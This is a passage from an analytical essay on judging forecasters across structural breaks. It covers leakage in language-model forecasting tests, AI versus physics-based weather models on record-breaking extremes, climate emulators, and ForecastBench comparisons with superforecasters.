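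The replay does not count false alarms. The intercept correction reduced the error in the 2021 annual average by about 3.3 points, but it would have added an error of the same size in a year when the uncorrected forecast was right. On that measure, the correction helps only if the analogy holds more than half the times a forecaster invokes it. To estimate how often it holds, a forecaster would have to apply one fixed rule at every date since the 1970s, including the dates when oil prices jumped and inflation did not follow.

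### Machine learning before and after the pandemic

One way to limit hindsight is to run the same models through a long period and compare their accuracy before and after a break. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) did this for several US series. The table shows each method's RMSE one quarter ahead, divided by that of a simple autoregression, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate. "Before" covers 2007 to 2019. "After" starts in 2021 for inflation and 2022 for unemployment, and runs to early 2025.

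| Forecaster | Unemployment, before | Unemployment, after | Inflation, before | Inflation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGB+ | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

The ranking of these forecasters before the pandemic would have been a poor guide to their ranking afterwards. LGB+, Goulet Coulombe's own method combining decision trees with linear terms, was the most accurate on unemployment before the pandemic but less accurate than the autoregression afterwards. On inflation, the professional forecasters went from the best of the five to the worst, and kernel ridge regression went from the worst to the best.

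The ratio for TabPFN, a pretrained foundation model for tables of data, barely changed for unemployment one quarter ahead. Two quarters ahead, it rose from 0.87 to 1.22, and for industrial production it rose from 1.03 to 1.85. These ratios also depend on how accurate the autoregression was. The later unemployment figures cover only 13 quarters and leave out 2020 and 2021, so they measure accuracy after the shock.

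Several of the models failed in 2022 for the opposite reason from 2021. When interest rates rose, indicators that had declined before past recessions declined again, and these models forecast a recession that never came. Of the forecasters Goulet Coulombe compared, only the professionals avoided this mistake across the measures of real activity.

Time-series foundation models appear to have performed much better in New Zealand. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests them on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of GDP growth, for the whole country and for three broad sectors. The table gives the average absolute error for the goods-producing industries, in percentage points.

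| Method | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.19 | 11.13 | 1.71 |
| ARIMA, a standard linear model | 1.13 | 8.73 | 4.71 |
| TimeGPT | 1.02 | 9.50 | 3.85 |
| Moirai, base version | 0.30 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

Every method's error rose about eight- or ninefold during the pandemic. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also report that the foundation models' forecasts stayed biased for a time after the shock. But they describe Moirai as resilient because its errors remained much smaller than the others'.

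That advantage is suspiciously large. Moirai received only past growth figures, which contained no sign of the coming lockdowns. When Sprangers and colleagues inserted a shift after the forecast origin, it reduced the accuracy of all their methods about equally. On the New Zealand data, Moirai's error in the pandemic was a quarter of the error from repeating the last value, and the same ratio held in the calm years before. Leakage would explain both results. Moirai's training archive includes economic and financial series, and Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the New Zealand data may have been in the models' training sets. Until someone rules this out, the figures are weak evidence that Moirai can handle a break.

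### Language models with invented careers

Stevanović's other experiment used language models and was designed to work around leakage. It started from a pattern in American households' inflation expectations. In February 2021, people over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while people under 40 expected 3.0%. The older group remembered the 1970s, but it had also expected about half a percentage point more inflation than the younger group before 2020, so part of its success in 2021 came from a habit of expecting higher inflation.

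To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the same economic data under three personas. One was an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, another was an economist who had started in the mid-2000s, and the third had no biography. The models forecast 2021 inflation using the data available in January, April, July and October of that year. Each model made five forecasts for each persona and date, for a total of 120.

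| Data available in | Experienced persona | Young persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 |

Both models' training data covered 2021, so the forecasts themselves are not evidence of foresight. Stevanović relies on the gap instead. Let E and Y be the forecasts that the two personas would give without leakage, and let λ be the amount by which leakage moves a forecast. If λ is the same for both, it cancels:

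(E + λ) − (Y + λ) = E − Y.

The weak point is the assumption that λ is the same for both personas. The experienced persona's biography mentions the oil embargo and stagflation of the 1970s, as do many articles about the inflation of 2021. The biography could therefore lead the model to use more of what it had learned about 2021. Stevanović replies that such leakage would not shrink over the year, whereas the gap fell to 0.38 points by October, as expected if the young persona was learning from new data.

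Much of that decline occurred because official data covered nine of the twelve months by October, so the personas could differ only on the last three. Their forecasts for those months differed by 1.5 points on average, about as much as their full-year forecasts had in January. The decline is therefore only weak evidence against uneven leakage.

The experiment does show that a short biography can move a language model's inflation forecast by more than a percentage point. According to the written explanations, the experienced persona treated rapid money growth as a warning, while the young one dismissed it because money growth after 2008 had not led to inflation. Each view had a real precedent, and the experiment doesn't show how a forecaster should have chosen between them beforehand.

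### Fake dates

Many researchers simply tell a language model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether this works. They put the same forecasting question to a model twice:

1. The first prompt gives a real date, such as May 15, 2005, with the interest rate, growth and inflation figures of that time. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002.
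2. The second prompt gives the same figures and the same instruction but says that the date is February 15, 2030.

A model that followed the instruction would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They asked for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and GDP growth a year ahead, and collected 100 answers to each prompt for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. All three models failed this test for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

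The gaps were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast low growth, inflation and interest rates. Given the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation and forecast higher values for all three.

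Failing this test does not prove that a model used the outcome. In the November 2008 case, the instruction excluded everything after November 2005, and Kimi-K2 often mentioned financial stress from the years in between, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about. But the failure shows that the instruction does not work, and some answers explicitly used hindsight. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as of August 2008, Qwen3 based its answer partly on the "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

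Such open references were rare. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible argument from the figures in the prompt, and only the comparison with the fake date raised doubts about it. Reading a model's explanation is therefore not enough to rule out leakage.

A model might also react to the year 2030 itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date while keeping the information limit near the models' release. Varying the fake date usually changed the forecasts much less than replacing a real date with a fake one, though Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. All three models date from 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so newer systems may behave differently.

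### Leakage through search and through the choice of questions

Giving a forecaster a search engine can also leak information about the future. Date filters often fail because websites update old pages without changing the date. The ranking of results can also reveal later events, even when every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

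Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how strongly information from after the forecast date affects forecasts. They split a model's written reasoning into separate claims and found the earliest date each claim could have been public. They also estimated each claim's influence, which is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added to different combinations of the others. Their leakage rate is the share of total influence from claims dated after the forecast. If three claims have influences of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last is dated after the forecast, the rate is 20%.

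They applied this to three models and 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The table shows the range across the models.

| Method | Events before the end of training | Events after the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Search with a check on every claim | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The models could not have learned the outcomes of the later events in training, so the 16.7% to 18.5% must come almost entirely from web pages that passed the date filter. Testing a model only on events after its training period therefore gives little protection against leakage if the model can search the web after those events. The check in the last row removes claims that are too recent and makes the final forecast from the rest. On the earlier events, it cut leakage by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy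 by at most 1.5 points.

These rates include only leakage that is visible in a model's written output. DeepSeek-V3.1's plausible explanations and the hidden influences that Sarfati and colleagues found suggest that some leakage does not appear in the text. The true rates are therefore probably higher, and a forecast that passes the check may still be influenced by hindsight.

Leakage can also come from the questions. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced in this way.

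Questions written from old news have a related fault, because journalists mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, simple classifiers answered over 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting patterns in the questions. Questions about past breaks are especially prone to this. An evaluator in 2026 will naturally ask about banks that failed or currencies that collapsed, and rarely about the many that came under strain and survived, so a forecaster that always predicts disaster would do well.

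Even recent events are a safe test only if the evaluator knows when a model's training data end. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues still recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after a model's release.

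### Why leakage is worst for breaks

If some leakage is unavoidable, an evaluator can't work out how much to subtract from the score by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the models' training ended. None of the models could have memorized an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, which is the pattern that evaluators take for leakage. Their advantage over the crowd's forecasts was up to 0.061 Brier points larger on the older questions.

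A model's forecasts can get worse after its training ends even without leakage, because its legitimate knowledge goes out of date. It has better background information for an event one month after training than for one a year after. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions are added. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on old questions, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1.

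They also derive which questions benefit most from leakage. Let P be the probability that the model would give honestly, and let Y be the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Suppose leakage pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, so that the model states

(1 − w)P + wY.

The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest one. Since the Brier score squares the error, leakage improves the score by

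(P − Y)² × w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the second factor is 0.75, so a model that moves halfway to the answer gets 75% of the benefit of moving all the way. With w = 0.3, the model moves 30% of the way and gets 51% of the benefit.

The first factor explains why breaks are the worst case for leakage. Suppose an event happens that the model would have given a 90% chance without leakage. Its Brier score would be 0.01, and moving the forecast halfway to the truth would improve the score by less than 0.01. If the model would have given the event a 10% chance, as it might for the failure of a major bank, the score would be 0.81, and moving halfway would improve it by 0.61. Because breaks surprise forecasters, leakage can improve their scores more. Breaks are also among the most heavily covered events in training text, which tends to raise w.

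The forecaster from the first section, with a perfect record and a hidden failure, shows how misleading leakage can be. Its average Brier score was 0.57 on the 40 questions affected by a break. If leakage in a replay had pulled each of those forecasts halfway to the outcome, the score would have been 0.14. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so the forecaster would have appeared skilled on the questions where it did worst.

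Measuring leakage requires a reference from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is the date when training ended. Without leakage, accuracy should change smoothly around that date, so a jump in the error just after it indicates leakage just before it. The second is another model that could not have seen any of the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.12 on older questions and 0.18 on newer ones, while the comparison model goes from 0.16 to 0.19 on the same questions. The comparison model's rise of 0.03 estimates the normal loss of accuracy. The other 0.03 of the tested model's rise is leakage, so its adjusted score on the older questions is 0.15.

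Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in one of two otherwise matched models. These methods detected it and found none in the clean model. Among leading models, the methods found one clear case of leakage at the end of training. Five others had done better on older questions than on newer ones but showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, so the usual comparison can also raise false suspicions.

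Neither reference helps much with the 2008 crisis. A jump at the end of a model's training measures leakage only for events close to that date. A clean second model would have to be trained only on text from before the crisis, and Zhang and Stadie point out that such an outdated model could not substitute for a current one. The adjustment works best for recent events, few of which are structural breaks.

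## Weather and climate beyond the historical record

Weather models mostly avoid this kind of leakage. They learn from dated measurements instead of news and commentary, so researchers can test them on a year that began after their training ended. Every year, some places also break their local records for heat, cold or wind. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) divided the world's land outside Antarctica into grid cells and checked each one twice a day through 2022. They found 5,129 cases of heat, 1,665 of cold and 2,971 of wind that broke the cell's monthly record for 1979–2021. A single heatwave covers many neighboring cells, so there were far fewer independent events, but economic history has no comparable set of record-breaking cases.

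A weather record alone is not a structural break, because air obeys the same physical laws at 41°C as at 39°C. It resembles the heat wave in the electricity example, where an input left its familiar range but the rule stayed the same. Physics-based models solve the same equations whether or not conditions break a record. AI models learn from only a few decades of past weather, and what they learn may not hold for conditions outside that range. Some local records are less novel than they look, though, because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a global model's training data may include similar conditions from somewhere else.

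### The case against AI models

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

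All three AI models are deterministic, so they give one value for each place and time. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, that forecast is 39°C. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimize absolute error, which favors the median, also a middle value. HRES simulates one possible future, so it could give 36°C or 42°C in the same example. Averages and medians usually reach record values less often than a single simulated future does, even if the model behind them is perfect. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison does not separate the type of forecast from its quality.

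### Selecting cases by outcome

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues also measured errors only on the occasions when a record fell. This makes even a perfect mean forecast look bad. Suppose that the temperature's departure from normal is

Y = X + U,

where a forecaster can know X in advance but not U. Both are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best mean forecast is X, and over all days its errors average zero.

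On days when Y turned out to be 4, X and U each contributed 2 on average, because they play identical parts in the sum. The forecast therefore fell short by an average of 2, half the outcome. On days when Y was 6, it fell short by an average of 3. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, as it did for the AI models, even though nothing limits this forecaster's ability to extrapolate. The forecast also exceeds 4 less often than the outcome does, about once in 32,000 days compared with about once in 430.

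Selecting days by the forecast causes no such bias. On days when the forecast was 2, outcomes averaged 2.

Scoring forecasts only on days chosen by their outcome also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a rival doubles each of the honest forecaster's forecasts. On days when the outcome was 4, the rival's forecasts average 4 and have a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4.5 for the honest forecaster. Over all days, the rival's mean squared error is still 2, but the honest forecaster's is 1. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

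Selection alone does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on actual records. In this example, a perfect simulation of one possible future would give X + V, where V has the same distribution as U but is independent of it. V still averages zero on days when Y is 4, so the simulation also falls short by 2 on average, and its mean squared error is 5.5. It would produce the right number of records but often on the wrong days. Wessel and colleagues found that on records HRES was warmer than the average of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, whereas a random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be warmer about half the time. HRES may have contained information that the ensemble lacked, or it may have matched the peculiarities of the data used to judge it.

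### A score for the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on extremes without discarding the ordinary days. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, write it for high extremes as

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫_t^∞ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where t is a threshold that the evaluator fixes in advance, such as the old record. The rest is the ordinary CRPS, but the sum now covers only values above t.

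Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of being 42°C and an 80% chance of being 38°C. The table shows the scores of three forecasts, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 42°C | Score if it reaches 38°C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42°C, otherwise 38°C | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 38°C for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 42°C for certain | 0 | 2 | 1.60 |

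The honest forecast has the best average score over all days, but an evaluator who looked only at days with a record would prefer a forecaster who always predicts a record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) ignores errors below the threshold, so an evaluation also needs the ordinary CRPS.

### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Newer AI models produce ensembles, sets of possible futures that together give a probability for each outcome. In October 2026, two studies tested such ensembles on record-breaking weather and reached a different conclusion from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues.

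Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at lead times of 2 to 10 days. They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the month's local extreme from year to year. The table shows how much the AI ensembles reduced the threshold-weighted CRPS, judged against ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. Each range covers all four AI ensembles.

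| Type of record | Days ahead | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat | 10 | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold | 2 | 34–41% | 20–42% |

In forecasts made ten days ahead, the AI ensembles were 9% to 17% better than the physics-based ensemble at the threshold for a cold record. At the most extreme cold threshold, the AI ensemble U-Cast was 4% worse.

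Wind was harder for the AI ensembles to forecast. In two-day forecasts of wind at the old record, three of them scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of wind two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 each scored about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every lead time, both at the record and beyond it.

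WeatherNext 2's growing advantage on heat comes mostly from avoiding false alarms, which is useful but doesn't show that the model can foresee extreme heat. Only 28 cases went two standard deviations beyond the old record, and most of the gain came from occasions when no such heat occurred. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble gave these records about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was 61% better than the ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS on the 28 cases was 18% worse.

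The evidence on cold is stronger. In 203 cases of cold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold-weighted score of 0.38°C two days ahead, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74°C. All four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one in the cases where the extreme cold arrived.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Weather services routinely make such corrections. The middle column shows the reduction in the Brier score for records three days ahead, and the last column gives the range over all lead times.

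| Ensemble | Brier score reduction | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen, an operational GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction eliminated most of the misses, so the raw ensemble's worst fault was forecasts that were too narrow or too cool. But the last column selects cases by outcome, which favors ensembles that predict too many records. The number of records that fell was only 72% of what the corrected ensemble's probabilities implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2.

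In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts for London four and a half days ahead. The physics-based ensemble then converged on temperatures that were too low, and 12 hours ahead all its members were still below the actual temperature. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, kept substantial probability near the actual temperature.

Deterministic AI models may also contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts show. Biegert and colleagues replaced each forecast for 2020 with a distribution based on the outcomes of similar forecasts, requiring higher forecasts to produce higher distributions. With this method, a model that always forecast 38°C before a 42°C day would not be penalized for the 4°C error. After this adjustment, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested.

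This measures a forecast's potential, because the conversion was fitted to the same 2020 outcomes used for scoring. In a separate check on Pangu-Weather and HRES, Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to 2018 and 2019, and the ranking was mostly unchanged at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Such a conversion would still depend on a stable relation between forecasts and outcomes, so a structural break could make it unreliable.

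### Two versions of the truth

These studies evaluate forecasts against estimates that combine observations with a physics-based model, because no instrument measures the temperature everywhere. One such estimate, ERA5, uses a fixed version of the European Centre's model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the starting state of each HRES forecast and has a spacing of about 9 kilometres. The two often disagree about extremes. On the grid that Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

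Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the deterministic models to see how much this matters. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in degrees, of the same two-day-ahead forecasts for the same 2020 heat records, measured against different references.

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
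| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES performs worst of the four models against ERA5 but best against HRES-fc0. Neither reference is neutral, because the AI models were trained on ERA5 and HRES shares a physical model with HRES-fc0. On observed wind records, however, HRES has the smallest error against both references, which is the strongest remaining support for the original criticism of deterministic AI models.

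The choice of reference also matters for the first study. Biegert and colleagues point out that in the main comparison, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the European Centre's own analyses. HRES also won when they judged every model against those analyses, but the table shows that this reference favors HRES on temperature.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) makes a more even comparison. It compares HRES in 2022 with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora that start from the same analyses as HRES, and it scores all four against those analyses. In a comparison of this kind described by Biegert and colleagues, HRES did best on the cases where a record fell. When the forecasts were converted to probabilities and given a threshold-weighted score, HRES led at short lead times but not consistently at longer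 ones. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, while HRES mostly erred by raising false alarms.

The ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both of Wessel and colleagues' AI ensembles on the Brier score for records three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020, beating the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but coming last against HRES-fc0.

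Weather stations are a more independent check, although both references incorporate their readings. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains cover only one year and are smaller than those against HRES-fc0, but they make it unlikely that the AI advantage on heat comes only from the choice of reference.

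### Hurricanes and typhoons

Tropical cyclones test whether AI models can forecast violent and relatively rare weather. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble on storms that reached at least hurricane strength. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a map of probability density and scored the density at the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare, and GenCast beat it on 78%.

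Both AI models underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0. The selection of strong storms can't easily explain this difference, because it would make the mean forecast of all three ensembles look weak. The training data may contribute, since cyclone winds in ERA5 are also too weak. The AI models did reproduce the link between strong winds and low pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN, compared with −0.88 for HRES-fc0. The study included only known storms, so it does not show how often the models predict storms that never form.

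The study also leaves open what would happen with a storm more intense than any in the training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) reports that in experiments by Sun and colleagues in 2025, AI models could reproduce extremes within the range of their training data but failed on new ones.

### When the climate itself changes

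A forecaster looking ten days ahead can treat the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as fixed. Over decades, carbon dioxide levels and ocean temperatures change, and the distribution of weather shifts. The laws of physics still hold, so for a model that contains them and receives the right conditions, only the inputs are new. For a model without carbon dioxide among its inputs, the same change can act as a structural break, just as warming was a location shift for the electricity model that left out temperature.

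Climate emulators are AI models that simulate all or part of the atmosphere or ocean over long periods, using a fraction of the usual computing power. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 yet, so researchers look for substitute tests in the data they have.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, used the change of seasons as a stand-in for climate change. They trained up to 200 designs of small neural network to estimate monthly rainfall. One version of each design was trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and another was trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that handled the change of season better also handled the change of climate better.

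They then trained 336 emulators of small-scale processes such as clouds, each on a single season, and tested them on the other three. Their measure was

relative error = error of a model trained on another season / error of a model trained on the test season.

If a winter-trained emulator has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the winter-trained emulator's relative error is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. Dividing the errors removes the effect of some seasons being harder to predict, which complicated the study of road traffic. Larger shifts increased error more, unlike in the traffic study, and this held across regions, variables and designs. For sunlight and heat radiation at the surface, a physical formula with only 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy in new seasons, though it was the least accurate in the season it was trained on.

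Stanley-Clamp and colleagues go too far in concluding that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalize. Emulators in real use train on every season, and extrapolating from a full year of data to a somewhat warmer world is easier than predicting summer without having trained on it.

Subel and Zanna trained an ocean emulator on a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate, then ran it under the conditions of 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the year. They compared the results with the physics-based model's simulation of that period. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, the emulator's changes in the seasonal cycle had a correlation of 0.87 with the physics-based model's changes, but only 66% of their amplitude. Emulators reproduced the seasonal difference almost exactly on climates that matched their training.

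The emulator received the surface winds and heat flows of the new climate as inputs, which helped it considerably. Two simpler models with the same inputs but no memory of the ocean's state reached correlations of only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator had evidently learned something about how the ocean works. But it failed to reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean. The test was also fairly mild. In any region, at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values lay outside the range of the training simulation, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of doubled carbon dioxide. A muted response even in a mild test is a bad sign for projections of a much warmer world.

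### The right trend for the wrong reason

Emulators can also match the past without having learned what caused it. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined atmospheric emulators from a joint project. Most were trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2014 and then run to 2024, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs but not carbon dioxide. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. Physics-based models gave 0.63°C to 1.06°C, while the emulators ranged from a cooling of 0.28°C to a warming of 1.18°C.

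The emulators may have gotten some results right for the wrong reasons. Most of them reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, even though their inputs included neither of its causes, rising carbon dioxide and changes in ozone. Baxter and colleagues suggest that these emulators linked the cooling to sea temperatures, which rose over the same years. This error would stay hidden as long as sea temperatures and the missing causes changed together.

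Another emulator, cBottle-1-3, seemed to reproduce a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. The correlation between its winds and those in ERA5 was 0.98 during the training period and −0.1 afterwards. The model generates each moment separately from the date and sea temperatures, so it cannot carry a cycle forward from one moment to the next. It had probably memorized which winds went with which pattern of sea temperatures.

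Its land temperatures failed in a different way. After 2014, they were 0.85°C too cold on average, although they tracked year-to-year changes better than before, with the correlation rising from 0.78 to 0.87. A location shift produces this kind of bias, and an evaluator who checked only the correlation would have missed it.

Baxter and colleagues also ran ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that does take carbon dioxide as an input. Given the observed rise in carbon dioxide, it reproduced the warming of the land. When they held carbon dioxide constant but let the seas warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. In a similar experiment, physics-based models still produced about two thirds of their land warming (0.60°C of 0.90°C), because warmer seas heat the land. The historical record cannot separate the effect of carbon dioxide from that of warmer seas, since carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose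 together. If carbon dioxide stopped rising while the oceans continued to warm, ACE2-ERA5 would probably show little further warming over land, and the physics-based models would show much more.

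## Live forecasting contests

In a live contest, organizers collect probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known. Because the outcomes don't exist when the forecasts are made, they can't leak to the forecasters. Paleka and colleagues call this the ideal way to evaluate a forecasting system, though it can take months or years. Organizers also can't choose when a structural break happens, so a contest can test how forecasters handle one only if the break comes while the contest is running and affects its questions.

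### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates about share prices, economic statistics and similar series. The other half are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability.

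Because forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty, as it explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For a market question, the adjusted score is

(p − y)² − (q − y)²,

where p is the forecaster's probability, q is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. This is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so zero means as accurate as the market and lower is better. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty.

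The published figure is the Brier Index, where higher is better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the formula for market questions as

100 × (1 − √(A + C)),

where A is the forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all questions. A forecaster with a perfect record would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50.

The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024.

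### The parity announcement

In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy.

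Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about new, one-off events. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated the market scores as of August 11.

| Forecaster | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
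| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | – | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to forecasters | 0.0076 | – | 70.9 |

Cassi and the superforecasters differ by 0.0047, about a seventh of the width of either interval. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

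### Copying the market

The last row of the table is relevant to an objection from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, that a system could do well by repeating the crowd's forecast. Forecasters on market questions see the market price from ten days before the due date, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

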